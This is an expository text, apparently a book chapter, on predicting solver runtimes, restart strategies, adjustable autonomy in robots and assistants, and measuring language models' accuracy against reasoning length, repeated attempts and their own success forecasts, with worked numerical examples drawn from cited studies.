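In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) tested several prediction methods on 11 algorithms and 35 sets of problems. The problems included SAT, shortest tours and mixed integer programming, which is optimisation where some quantities must be whole numbers. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did best overall. The table gives some of the errors as factors, so 3 means that a typical prediction was too high or too low by a factor of three.

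| Solver and problems | Ridge regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Minisat, SAT competition problems | 10 | 3.0 |
| Minisat, software verification | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| CryptoMinisat, industrial SAT problems | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Gurobi, varied mixed integer problems | 32 | 15 |
| Concorde, tours of random points | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Minisat's times on the competition problems varied by almost six orders of magnitude, so a prediction within a factor of three is informative. Even ridge regression was accurate enough for SATzilla to win medals, because choosing a solver only requires ranking the solvers' times correctly. If the predictions for two solvers are 10 and 1,000 seconds, and each is off by a factor of five, the first solver is still faster.

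Meeting a deadline requires more accurate predictions. Suppose an agent needs an answer within 60 seconds and predicts that a solver will take 40. If its prediction errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are typically a factor of three, the solver has about a 35 percent chance of missing the deadline.

Better features can also take longer to calculate. On industrial problems, which took Minisat an average of 1,146 seconds, features such as the number of variables took almost no time to calculate, but predictions based on them were typically off by a factor of 8.7. Features that took 24 seconds reduced this to 3.7, and the full set, which took 231 seconds, reduced it only to 3.3. On the software verification problems, Minisat needed less than a second on average, while even relatively quick features took about five, so the agent should just run the solver.

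Some programs can fail no matter how long they run, so an agent may also need to predict the probability of success. Hutter and colleagues describe a system by Howe and co-authors that predicted this probability and the running time for several planners, then tried them in order of probability divided by time. For example, if one planner has a 60 percent chance of success and takes 30 seconds, and another has a 90 percent chance and takes 90 seconds, their scores are 0.02 and 0.01. If their failures are independent, starting with the first planner takes 30 + 0.4 × 90 = 66 seconds on average, compared with 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 93 seconds when starting with the second.

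### Why an average can mislead

A solver's running time can vary greatly between runs on the same problem, because many solvers choose at random between options that look equally good. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) ran a solver 10,000 times on one school timetabling problem. They counted how often it backtracked, meaning that it abandoned a partial solution and returned to an earlier choice. The solver found a timetable within 1,000 backtracks in 80 percent of the runs, but 5 percent were still unfinished after 1,000,000.

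The average tells an agent little about such a solver. On another problem, completing a partly filled grid, half the runs finished within one backtrack, yet the average kept jumping as Gomes and colleagues added more runs, because a single very long run could change it. They modelled these long tails with

Pr(*X* > *x*) ≈ *Cx*^(−*α*), with *α* between 0 and 2

where *X* is the number of backtracks. If *α* is 1 or less, the average is infinite. In the timetabling problem, the share of unfinished runs fell only from 20 to 5 percent as the number of backtracks grew a thousandfold, which corresponds to an *α* of about 0.2. The solver must finish eventually, so its true average is finite, but a sample of runs may be a very poor guide to it.

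Averaging the logarithm of runtime, as SATzilla's regression does, gives a steadier number but hides how long the slowest runs take. A solver that needs 1 second on half its runs and 10,000 seconds on the other half has the same average logarithm as a solver that always takes 100 seconds, but its average time is about 5,000 seconds.

### Restarting a run

When a randomised solver's run times have a long tail, an agent can save time by restarting long runs with new random choices. In the timetabling problem, a run has an 80 percent chance of finishing within 1,000 backtracks. An agent that restarts whenever a run reaches 1,000 backtracks therefore needs an average of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 runs, which is at most 1,250 backtracks on average. Without restarts, the average is at least 50,000, because 5 percent of runs pass 1,000,000 backtracks. With restarts, the chance of still having no timetable after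 10,000 backtracks is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million.

If *T* is the length of a run without restarts and *c* is the cutoff, the expected total is

expected total = E[min(*T*, *c*)] / Pr(*T* ≤ *c*)

The numerator is the average length of a run with the cutoff, and dividing by the chance that a run succeeds accounts for the repeated attempts. An agent that knows the full distribution can evaluate the formula for each value of *c* and choose the best. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that a fixed cutoff is the best possible restart rule when the agent knows the distribution and learns nothing from a run except whether it has finished. For an agent that doesn't know the distribution, they gave a schedule of gradually increasing cutoffs that is within a logarithmic factor of the best.

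Restarting can also do harm. If every run takes exactly 1,500 backtracks, an agent that restarts after 1,000 will never finish. Gomes, Fernàndez Camon and colleagues (2005) stress that long tails don't occur on all problems, so an agent needs some evidence about the problem it is solving. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) uses the problem's features to predict the distribution of run times. A random forest predicts the distribution's type, neural networks predict its parameters, and the agent calculates a restart cutoff from these predictions. On hard problems this made the solver more than 1.21 times as fast on average, without slowing it on easier ones.

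### Predicting a long run from its beginning

A fixed cutoff stops a run based only on its length. In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (2013, first published in 2001), Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues looked for early signs that a run would be long. Their problems were 34-by-34 grids with 380 blank cells, which a solver had to fill so that each of 34 colours appeared once in every row and column. They ran a solver 5,000 times on one grid and recorded measures such as the depth of the search and how evenly the blanks were spread. A decision tree used the first 1,000 choices in each run to predict whether that run would be shorter than the median.

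They trained the tree on 4,000 of the runs and tested it on the rest, where it was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a prediction from the overall distribution. These runs all used one grid, which the solver had already completed thousands of times. With a different grid for each run, which is closer to an agent's usual situation, the tree was right 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent from the overall distribution. When they predicted the runs of a general SAT solver on a single grid, accuracy was only 60 percent. The facts recorded about that solver were mostly not specific to these grids.

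An agent can use the prediction to restart early. It observes a run for *O* steps and restarts if it predicts that the run won't finish within *L*. Otherwise it continues up to *L* and then restarts if necessary. If the prediction has accuracy *A*, and *P*_O and *P*_L are the chances that a run finishes within *O* and *L* steps, then

average number of runs = 1 / (*A*(*P*_L − *P*_O) + *P*_O)

average steps per run ≤ *O* + (*L* − *O*)(*A* *P*_L + (1 − *A*)(1 − *P*_L))

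For instance, suppose no run finishes in the first 1,000 steps and 30 percent finish within 10,000. The step counts below are upper bounds because they treat every successful run as taking the full 10,000 steps. If the agent predicts which runs will succeed with 90 percent accuracy, it needs about 3.7 runs on average, each averaging 4,060 steps, for a total of roughly 15,000. With a fixed cutoff of 10,000 steps, the total is about 33,000. If the predictions were no better than chance, the total would be almost 37,000, because the agent would abandon half of the runs that would have succeeded.

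For their first grid, Horvitz and colleagues calculated an average of 27,000 steps with early prediction, compared with 38,000 with the best fixed cutoff. They expected a better choice of *L* to improve this another tenfold. But each set of 5,000 runs took about five days to collect, so the method makes sense only if the agent will use the predictions many times.

### Learning when to ask for help

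When no program is likely to succeed, the agent may be able to hand the problem to a person. A competence-aware system is an agent, such as a robot, that learns from human feedback how much autonomy to use in each situation. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) builds such a system from three models. The domain model describes the task's states *S*, its actions *A*, and the likely results and costs of those actions. The autonomy model includes a set *L* of autonomy levels and a profile *κ*(*s*, *a*), which lists the levels the agent may use for action *a* in state *s*. The third model predicts the person's feedback.

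The combined model pairs each state and each action with a level of autonomy:

*S̄* = *S* × *L* and *Ā* = *A* × *L*

The robot chooses its level as part of its plan. It looks for the plan that reaches its goal at the lowest expected cost and uses only levels that *κ* allows.

Suppose a delivery robot can open doors alone or call a person. Opening a door takes it 5 seconds, and a failed attempt wastes another 60. At first it proposes each attempt to a supervisor, who approves 18 of 20 attempts on light doors and 4 of 20 on heavy ones. If the supervisor is right about which attempts would succeed, the expected time to open a door alone is 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 seconds for a light door and 5 + 0.8 × 60 = 53 for a heavy one. Calling a person takes 20 seconds, so the robot should open light doors itself, once *κ* permits it, and call someone for heavy ones.

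The same estimates can change a robot's route. Suppose one corridor takes 60 seconds plus the time to get through a heavy door, and another takes 70 seconds and has no doors. A robot that assumed it could open the door in 5 seconds would take the first corridor. But it needs help with the door, and getting through with help takes 20 seconds. The first route therefore takes 80 seconds, and the second is faster.

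Twenty attempts are not much evidence, however. Acting alone stops being worthwhile when a quarter of attempts fail. If the supervisor would reject a quarter of all attempts on a certain kind of door, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of two or fewer rejections in 20.

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) introduces gated exploration, a rule that lets a robot safely try new levels of autonomy in the presence of a human authority. It proves that, under standard assumptions about learning, the robot eventually uses the best level of autonomy in every situation, whatever its initial estimates of the feedback. In the paper's experiments, the system quickly learned the right level in almost all situations. Tests with people and a prototype autonomous vehicle were left for future work.

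The proof concerns what happens after enough feedback, but a delivery robot may rarely meet some kinds of door. The robot also learns from the supervisor's judgement, so if the supervisor is too cautious, the robot will keep asking for help it doesn't need. The robot's description of a situation may also omit something important. If the supervisor approves only half the attempts on light doors, perhaps because some open towards the robot, a single estimate for all light doors will be wrong both for those and for the rest. The researchers planned to use human feedback to identify such missing features.

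### When the person may not answer

Asking for help also takes a person's time, and the person may not reply. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011, first published in 2002) describes this problem in Electric Elves, a system that assisted the researchers' own group for more than six months. Each researcher had a software agent, named Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give a talk. Friday often couldn't predict whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. It could guess, or ask and wait, but an early version that committed to one or the other failed badly.

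Scerri and colleagues replaced this single choice with a sequence. Friday can ask the user, delay the meeting to gain time, and then decide for itself. Suppose a wrong decision wastes 20 minutes of the group's time and Friday's guesses are wrong 30 percent of the time, so guessing wastes 6 minutes on average. Asking takes 1 minute of the user's time, and the user has an even chance of answering before the meeting. If Friday asks first and guesses only if the user doesn't reply, the average falls to 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 minutes.

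If the user doesn't answer, Friday could also delay the meeting, at an inconvenience equal to 1 minute. If this gives the user another 50% chance of answering, the average inconvenience falls to 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 6) = 3 minutes. If Friday asked and waited indefinitely, the other attendees could be left waiting in the meeting room.

Friday planned such sequences with a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. Scerri and colleagues report that its thousands of decisions about when to act alone were consistently sensible, though the researchers were judging their own system. Some users still wanted to overrule it in particular circumstances, so the researchers let them prohibit certain actions or require others.

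### Checking the predictions against the record

A robot can also leave the decision to an operator and only report how likely it is to succeed. The van's agent, for example, could use its probabilistic profile to tell a dispatcher that the van has an 80 percent chance of finishing its deliveries before the shops close. The dispatcher could then send the van or give some of its parcels to another driver.

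The dispatcher can check these reports by grouping trips with the same forecast. If the van finished on time on only 26 of 40 trips with an 80 percent forecast, its success rate was 65 percent. If the forecast were correct, a result that poor would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so the dispatcher should suspect that the profile is out of date. The records may also show where the profile fails. For example, most of the late trips may have had more than 50 stops.

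The dispatcher can do this because the agent stores an explicit prediction and a record of what happened. The same kind of check works for SATzilla's regressions, the restart rules based on measured runs, and the delivery robot's feedback estimates. In each case the model is fitted to the system's own record, so someone can compare it with new results, find where it is wrong, and refit it.

An explicit model can still be hard to understand. Nikolić (2011) calls SATzilla complex and difficult to modify, and *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* proposes choosing a solver by its results on the most similar past problems. A user who doubts the choice can look at those problems. Horvitz and colleagues found that frequent changes in the average search depth were a sign of a short run. They had no intuitive explanation for the pattern, but they could test their decision tree on the 1,000 runs they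 had held out.

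## Measuring a language model's answers against computation

A language model does not come with a record of what its computation achieves, but anyone who can run the model can make one, much as Boddy and Dean measured their courier's planners. The tester gives the model questions with known answers, varies how much it computes, and counts how often it is right. The tester can vary the computation by changing how much text the model generates before its final answer, which researchers count in thinking tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), or by letting the model attempt each question several times.

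### Accuracy against thinking tokens

Suppose a tester stops a model at four points while it reasons about each of 100 maths problems, and makes it answer each time.

| Thinking tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 55 | 70 | 75 |

This is an expected performance profile, with accuracy as the measure of quality. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the average accuracy gives the whole distribution. After 4,000 tokens, the chance of a right answer is 0.70 and of a wrong one 0.30. An agent can use these figures as the delivery van used its own. If a right answer is worth 100 points and every 1,000 tokens subtract 4 points, the four limits have expected utilities of 36, 47, 54 and 43, so the model should think for 4,000 tokens.

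The table describes an average problem, but Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, plotted something close to a profile for a single question. After each line of a model's reasoning, they ended the thinking, sampled 128 answers, and recorded the share that were correct. This share often levelled off early, sometimes within the first 10 to 20 percent of the token allowance, while the model went on reasoning. All 128 answers at each point start from the same partial reasoning, so the curve describes one run, and another run on the same question might level off at a different point. The method also requires knowing the correct answer and a great deal of computing, so an agent couldn't use it on a new question.

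### Interrupting a model

A tester can stop a model partway by inserting the marker that normally ends its thinking, which makes the model answer from its reasoning so far. This treats the model as an interruptible algorithm. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested whether models behave like one. Their main experiments ran three publicly downloadable models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2) on three collections of maths problems and one of programming problems, LiveCodeBench. The hardest maths problems were from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

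For each problem, they recorded a complete run, then cut the reasoning off after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length. Accuracy generally rose with more thinking, as it should for an anytime algorithm. Magistral was a partial exception, since it did slightly better on programming problems when interrupted late than when left to finish.

Cutting a run at 30 percent requires knowing its full length. A user limited to 2,000 tokens doesn't know in advance whether that is most of the reasoning or a small part of it. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with fixed numbers of tokens and found consistent trends.

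The bigger problem is that a model may keep reasoning in its final answer after its thinking ends. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. As a result, final answers were sometimes ten times as long as usual when models were interrupted early on the harder problems. In one case, a model that was supposed to be writing a program filled it with comments in which it proposed a rule, tested it on the sample data, found that it failed and tried another.

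Leakage misplaces points on the curve. Suppose the model in the table usually writes a 300-token answer. If the tester cuts its thinking at 1,000 tokens and the answer grows tenfold, the model generates 4,000 tokens in total instead of 1,300. A plot of accuracy against thinking tokens would still show the result at 1,000, so early stopping would appear to use much less computation than it does.

Wu and colleagues also tried forcing models to begin their answers in the required format. On maths problems this tended to shorten answers but lowered accuracy. On programming problems it made little difference, because the models could still reason in comments. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, often gave its answer first and reasoned afterwards. When interrupted on a puzzle about three people's ages, it answered 12, then worked through the problem and arrived at 24.

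Telling a model to hurry can cause the opposite problem, in which it stops thinking too soon. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues let the models continue thinking but inserted a sentence saying the user wanted an answer as soon as possible. Accuracy held up on easy problems, but on hard ones some models stopped thinking almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percent. The paper calls this "panic" and defines it as using less than 1 percent of the remaining text allowance before thinking stops. The table shows how often this happened with GPT-OSS-20B.

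| Request to hurry arrives after | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 27.2% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

In one example, the model needed only a little more thinking. A lottery has 210 possible draws, of which 115 win a prize and one wins the grand prize. The task is to find the chance that a player who won a prize won the grand prize, which is 1/115. GPT-OSS-20B had already counted the 115 winning draws when the request arrived. It ended its thinking and repeated the count correctly in its answer, but wrote the final fraction as 1/105.

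GPT-OSS-120B stopped abruptly more often than the smaller version, in 52.8 percent of cases compared with 30.7 percent. Chain of Draft, a prompting method that asks for very brief reasoning, also raised the rate, from 3.8 to 13.1 percent with Qwen3-8B on AIME. When the request came near the end of a run, some models generated more text than they would have without the interruption, because they used tokens to respond to it.

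The computation axis is therefore unreliable in both directions, because a model may use far more computation than the tester allowed or far less. Counting every token the model generates, including those in the answer, corrects the first error. It also reveals the second, but the tester still can't tell what the model would have achieved by using the rest of its allowance.

Wu and colleagues also changed the problem during a run, for example by correcting a number in the question. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the correction came late. In many of the failures, the model wrote that the correction might not be genuine and then kept using the old number. When the researchers added a sentence in the model's own voice saying that the user had sent the correction, the issue went away on the two easier maths collections but not on AIME or the programming problems. So a profile made from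 undisturbed runs may greatly overestimate accuracy when a user changes the task partway through.

All these tests require access to the model's reasoning while it runs. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't allow this, so outsiders can't draw the same curve for those models.

### When more thinking makes an answer worse

Unlike a route planner, which can keep the best route it has found, a reasoning model can reach the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, measured how much this lowers accuracy. They ended Qwen3-4B-Thinking's thinking at every sentence boundary, recorded its answer each time, and then chose the best boundary for each question in hindsight.

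With this perfect stopping point, the error rate was 6 percent on maths problems and 5 percent on tasks that call software tools, about 8 percentage points lower on average than with full reasoning. The model also used 54 percent fewer thinking tokens on the maths and 89 percent fewer on the tool tasks. On AIME problems, stopping there corrected 61 percent of the failures.

These figures are upper bounds, because choosing the boundary requires knowing the right answer. Some of the gain is also luck. If a model switches back and forth between two answers, one of them right, the hindsight method always scores a success, even if the model had no good reason to prefer the right one. Such switches are common. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence and found that models briefly changed their answer about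 three times per run on multiple-choice and numerical questions.

Song and colleagues also devised a stopping rule that doesn't need the right answer. At the end of each sentence, it compares the probability of the likeliest next token with the probability of the marker that ends the thinking. It stops when

log (*p*continue / *p*stop) ≤ 0.1

which means that continuing is at most about 1.11 times as likely as stopping. On the model from the hindsight test, this rule saved 26.5 percent of the thinking tokens on six maths and science collections but lowered average accuracy from 83.7 to 79.7 percent. On the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy fell from 77.1 to 67.2 percent. The rule did better on tool tasks, where accuracy rose from 84.3 to 86.6 percent. On three other Qwen3 models, it saved 8 to 19 percent of the tokens on the maths and science questions and hardly changed accuracy. Knowing that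 a good stopping point exists is evidently much easier than finding it.

### Accuracy against the number of attempts

A tester can also leave the length of each run alone and vary how many times the model tries. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the model succeeds on *c* out of *n* attempts at a task, the standard estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

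where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* attempts contains only failures. With 8 successes in 32 attempts, for example, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.70. The tester calculates this for each task and averages the results.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, measured pass@*k* on tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer, such as repairing software or processing data. They compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with a much larger one, GLM-5.2. Each model made 32 attempts at every task, starting afresh each time, and the task's own tests decided whether it had succeeded. These are the results on OpenThoughts-TBLite, a collection of 100 tasks:

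| Model | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% |

Tmax-9B failed all 32 attempts at 16 of the tasks. If it had a 55.1 percent chance on every task, it would almost certainly have solved them all within that many attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder collection, its score rose from 31.5 to 61.8 percent, which left more than a third of the tasks unsolved.

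Tmax-9B did better on the first collection with 32 attempts than GLM-5.2 did with one. But the amount of computation in an attempt varies. Tmax-9B has 9 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion for each token. If their attempts were equally long, 32 by Tmax-9B would take roughly seven times as much computation as one by GLM-5.2.

More seriously, pass@*k* overstates what a user would get because it counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, while the user needs to know which one did. A SAT solver that restarts can check a proposed solution almost instantly, but a model that has configured a server 32 times may have no such test to tell which configuration works.

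Suvarna and colleagues therefore had each model read the logs of all 32 attempts, give each attempt a score between 0 and 1, and choose the one with the highest score. They measured the result as a share of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly:

gap recovered = (success rate of chosen attempts − pass@1) / (pass@32 − pass@1)

A perfect judge of Tmax-9B's attempts would have raised its success rate from 55.1 to 84 percent. When Tmax-9B judged its own attempts, it recovered only 23 percent of that gap, for a success rate of about 62 percent. GLM-5.2 recovered 72 percent of the gap on the same attempts, which raised the rate to about 76 percent.

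On one task, for example, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of its 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful, so its scores were almost no help in choosing among them. The judges in this experiment could only read the logs. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that a judge that ran its own tests might do better. Such a judge would also use more computation.

### Stopping when the answer settles

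Measured curves like these suggest that a controller, a separate program that watches the model, could save computation by ending the thinking once the answer stops changing. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, tried the simplest version, which makes the model answer at each sentence boundary and stops the run when the same answer has appeared a set number of times in a row. They also trained a small recurrent network to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would change again. The table gives accuracy for R1-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, with the share of tokens saved in brackets.

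| Questions | Full reasoning | Same answer repeated | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NaturalQuestions) | 35.0% | 38.4% (37%) | 38.0% (48%) |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 89.4% | 87.6% (18%) | 86.8% (33%) |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 91.0% | 55.0% (75%) | 90.0% (17%) |
| Science (GPQA) | 33.3% | 14.1% (76%) | 30.3% (18%) |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% (82%) | – |

The simple rule worked on easy questions and failed badly on hard ones. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the number of correct answers fell from 22 to 4. Liu and Wang also examined complete runs to find when the answer last changed. On AIME, this most often happened about nine-tenths of the way through, yet the rule cut 82 percent of the tokens. It treated a temporary plateau as the end of progress, as an agent using the one-step rule can do with an ordinary anytime algorithm.

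A settled answer can also be wrong. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a man plants a lemon tree for $90 and earns $7.50 a year from it after expenses. The question asked is how many years it will take before he starts earning money. The model calculated 12, checked its work and confirmed it. When the trained network ended the run earlier, the answer was also 12. Both answers are wrong, because after 12 years the man has only recovered his $90, and he first makes money in the thirteenth year.

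Datta and colleagues found that stopping early could save more computation with another small model, Qwen3-4B. On average across maths, multiple-choice, search and tool-selection tasks, the model changed its answer during the reasoning on only 32 percent of questions. The researchers counted a new answer only once it had lasted for several sentences. After the last change, the model generated an average of 760 more tokens. Simple stopping rules saved about 500 tokens per question with a 2 percent drop in accuracy. The researchers' average includes tool selection, where the answer almost never changed, so it may be a poor guide to problems as hard as those on AIME.

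Generating a trial answer after every sentence is itself expensive. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this by inserting the end marker and looking only at the probabilities of the next token, which takes about as much computation as generating one token. They calculate the entropy *E* of those probabilities after each line of reasoning and keep a running average *M* and a running measure *V* of how much the entropy varies:

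new *M* = (1 − *α*) *M* + *αE*

new *V* = (1 − *α*) *V* + *α* (*E* − new *M*)²

With *α* around 0.2, these mainly reflect the last five lines. The controller ends the thinking when *V* falls below a chosen threshold, so it stops once the entropy is steady, even if it is still high, because more reasoning no longer seems to be making the model more certain. On MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME problems, the method used 12 to 22 percent fewer tokens without lowering accuracy. A second, smaller model can calculate the entropy by reading the first one's reasoning, so the method also works when a company shows the reasoning but not the probabilities.

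### Setting a deadline from the difficulty

A controller can instead choose the limit before the model starts, as with a contract algorithm. In *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025) base the limit on how hard the question looks. They define difficulty as the share of wrong answers a group of models gives to a question, and divide their training questions into ten levels. For each level, they calculate the average length of the shortest correct answers. A separate language model then predicts the level of a new question, and the average length for that level becomes the limit.

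Every 250 tokens, or halfway to the deadline if that is sooner, the controller inserts a message with the number of tokens used and the number remaining. If the model hasn't answered by the deadline, the controller forces an answer. Pu and colleagues measured waste as the average number of tokens a model used beyond the length of the shortest correct answer any model had given to the same question.

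| Model | Excess tokens before | Excess tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 3,698 | 693 | 80% | 79% |
| QwQ-32B | 11,248 | 1,021 | 94% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B | 4,262 | 882 | 50% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1, 7B | 4,001 | 948 | 73% | 81% |
| DeepSeek R1, 8B | 5,755 | 1,148 | 92% | 80% |

The waste fell by at least three-quarters in every case, but accuracy fell for three of the five models, including the two best. All five ended up close to 80 percent, which suggests that the deadlines were limiting the stronger models. How the deadlines were set may explain this. If a model's correct answers to a question take 400, 900 and 1,100 tokens, a deadline set at the shortest, 400, would cut off the other two runs.

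Pu and colleagues tested the reminders on the smallest model, comparing them with forcing an answer at the deadline without warning. The reminders raised the score by 6 percent on MATH-500 and by 18 percent on a set of very easy maths questions, but made little difference on two other collections. A model that receives a token count can apparently adjust its reasoning to some extent, whereas the vaguer request to hurry in Wu and colleagues' experiments sometimes made the model stop reasoning altogether.

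### Training a model to think only when it helps

The alternative to an outside controller is to train the model to stop in good time. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* does this with a reward based on the value of computation. For a question *x* with correct answer *y*, the reward for a piece of reasoning *z* is

reward = log Pr(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log Pr(*y* | *x*) − *γ* × length of *z*

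The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, and *γ* is the penalty per token. Suppose *γ* is 0.01 and the model has a 0.2 probability of giving the correct answer without reasoning. A 50-token explanation that raises this to 0.8 scores log 4 − 0.5, or about 0.89. A 120-token explanation that raises it to 0.9 scores about 0.30, so training should favour the shorter one.

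In each round, the model generated four pieces of reasoning per question, and the researchers trained it on those with above-average rewards. They compared this method with STaR, a similar method that selects reasoning only by whether it leads to the correct answer. Across four question sets, the new method used 23 percent fewer tokens than STaR with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 32 percent fewer with an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy was slightly higher for both models.

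The researchers also checked whether the models had learned to adapt to the question or just to write less. They counted a question as easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller model used 50 percent fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34 percent for STaR. But for the larger model the figures were 36.0 and 35.9 percent, so its reasoning became shorter but not more adaptive. On an unfamiliar set of questions, the larger model scored 36.4 percent and STaR scored 40.2, although the margins of error overlap.

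If the penalty for computing changes, the model needs retraining with a different *γ*, just as Sung and colleagues' stopping networks would need new labels.

### Success against human working time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a similar-looking curve with a different horizontal axis. The curve plots a model's success rate against how long each task takes a skilled person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

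A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model might finish one of these tasks in five minutes, and the horizon doesn't imply that it would do better with more time. METR's curve normally falls as task length increases, because longer tasks tend to be harder, whereas a performance profile normally rises with computation. An agent could use METR's curve to decide whether to attempt a task, but not how many tokens to use on it.

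### Who holds the curve

The courier used its profile to decide what to do, but the language models in these studies don't use the curves that testers measured. A model that generates 8,000 tokens of reasoning doesn't look up its accuracy at 4,000, and changing the figures in the tester's spreadsheet would not change how long it reasons.

A controller that uses such measurements makes a difference, but the model itself does not use them. In Pu and colleagues' method, the model receives only the number of tokens left, while the information about how much reasoning a question needs stays in the program that set the deadline.

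A developer could write the curve into the model's instructions, and the model could then take it into account. To test whether it does, the developer could give the model one curve that levels off at 2,000 tokens and another that keeps rising to 8,000, and see whether the model stops sooner with the first.

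## Asking a language model whether it will succeed

A tester's curve usually averages over many problems, so a user with a single task may prefer to ask the model whether it will succeed, which takes only a few seconds.

### Collecting forecasts

The tester shows the model a task and, without letting it start, asks for the probability that it would succeed. The model then attempts the task in a separate conversation. Barkan, Black and Sourbut did this with short programming problems in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). They warned the model in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be a very costly mistake, but they didn't tell it to avoid overconfidence.

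For their command-line tasks, Suvarna and colleagues used a plainer prompt, with only the task description and a request for a number between 0 and 1. They asked five times and averaged the answers, then measured each model's success rate over 32 attempts at the task. Repeated attempts make a forecast easier to judge than a single pass or fail would. If a model forecasts 0.8 and succeeds 8 times in 32, for example, its forecast was too high.

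If a task is short, a reasoning model can solve it in its thinking and then report how that went, which is not a forecast. Barkan and colleagues therefore turned thinking off for the short problems, but this means the results describe reasoning models in a setting where few people would use them. A model usually can't solve command-line tasks in its thinking, because it has to type commands and see what happens.

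### Scoring forecasts

Suppose two agents attempted the same ten tasks, and both succeeded on the same four. Agent A had forecast a 0.8 chance of success for every task. Agent B had forecast 0.9 for the four tasks it succeeded on and 0.7 for the six it failed.

Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the success rate. A's overconfidence is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and B's is 0.78 − 0.40 = 0.38.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

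Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A scores (4 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.40, and B scores (4 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.298. An agent that knew nothing about its chances and always gave 0.5 would score 0.25, which is better than either.

Calibration error measures how far forecasts are from observed frequencies. The tester groups similar forecasts, finds the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A has one group with a gap of 0.40, so its calibration error is 0.40. B has a gap of 0.1 on the four tasks where it gave 0.9 and a gap of 0.7 on the other six, so its calibration error is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46.

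AUROC measures discrimination. The tester pairs every success with every failure, which gives 24 pairs here, and calculates the fraction in which the success had the higher forecast, counting a tie as half. All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. B ranked all 24 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. If B had given 0.95 for one of the failures, it would have ranked four pairs incorrectly, and its AUROC would have been 20/24, or about 0.83.

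The table adds Agent C, which succeeds on the same four tasks and gives 0.4 every time.

| Agent | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.298 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

C has the best score on three of the four measures, but its forecasts don't help an agent choose between tasks. Suppose an agent wins $1 for each success, loses $1 for each failure, and can decline any task. Accepting a task makes money on average if the probability of success is above 0.5. A and B would each accept all ten tasks and lose $2. C would decline all ten and earn nothing. But if B accepted only tasks with a forecast above 0.8, it would take the four it can do and earn $4. A and C could not select tasks this way, because each gives every task the same forecast.

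Overconfidence and discrimination therefore need separate measures. Anyone with a record of past results can see that B's forecasts are too high and move the threshold to compensate. Moving the threshold doesn't fix poor discrimination, because the forecasts for successes and failures are too similar for any threshold to separate them well.

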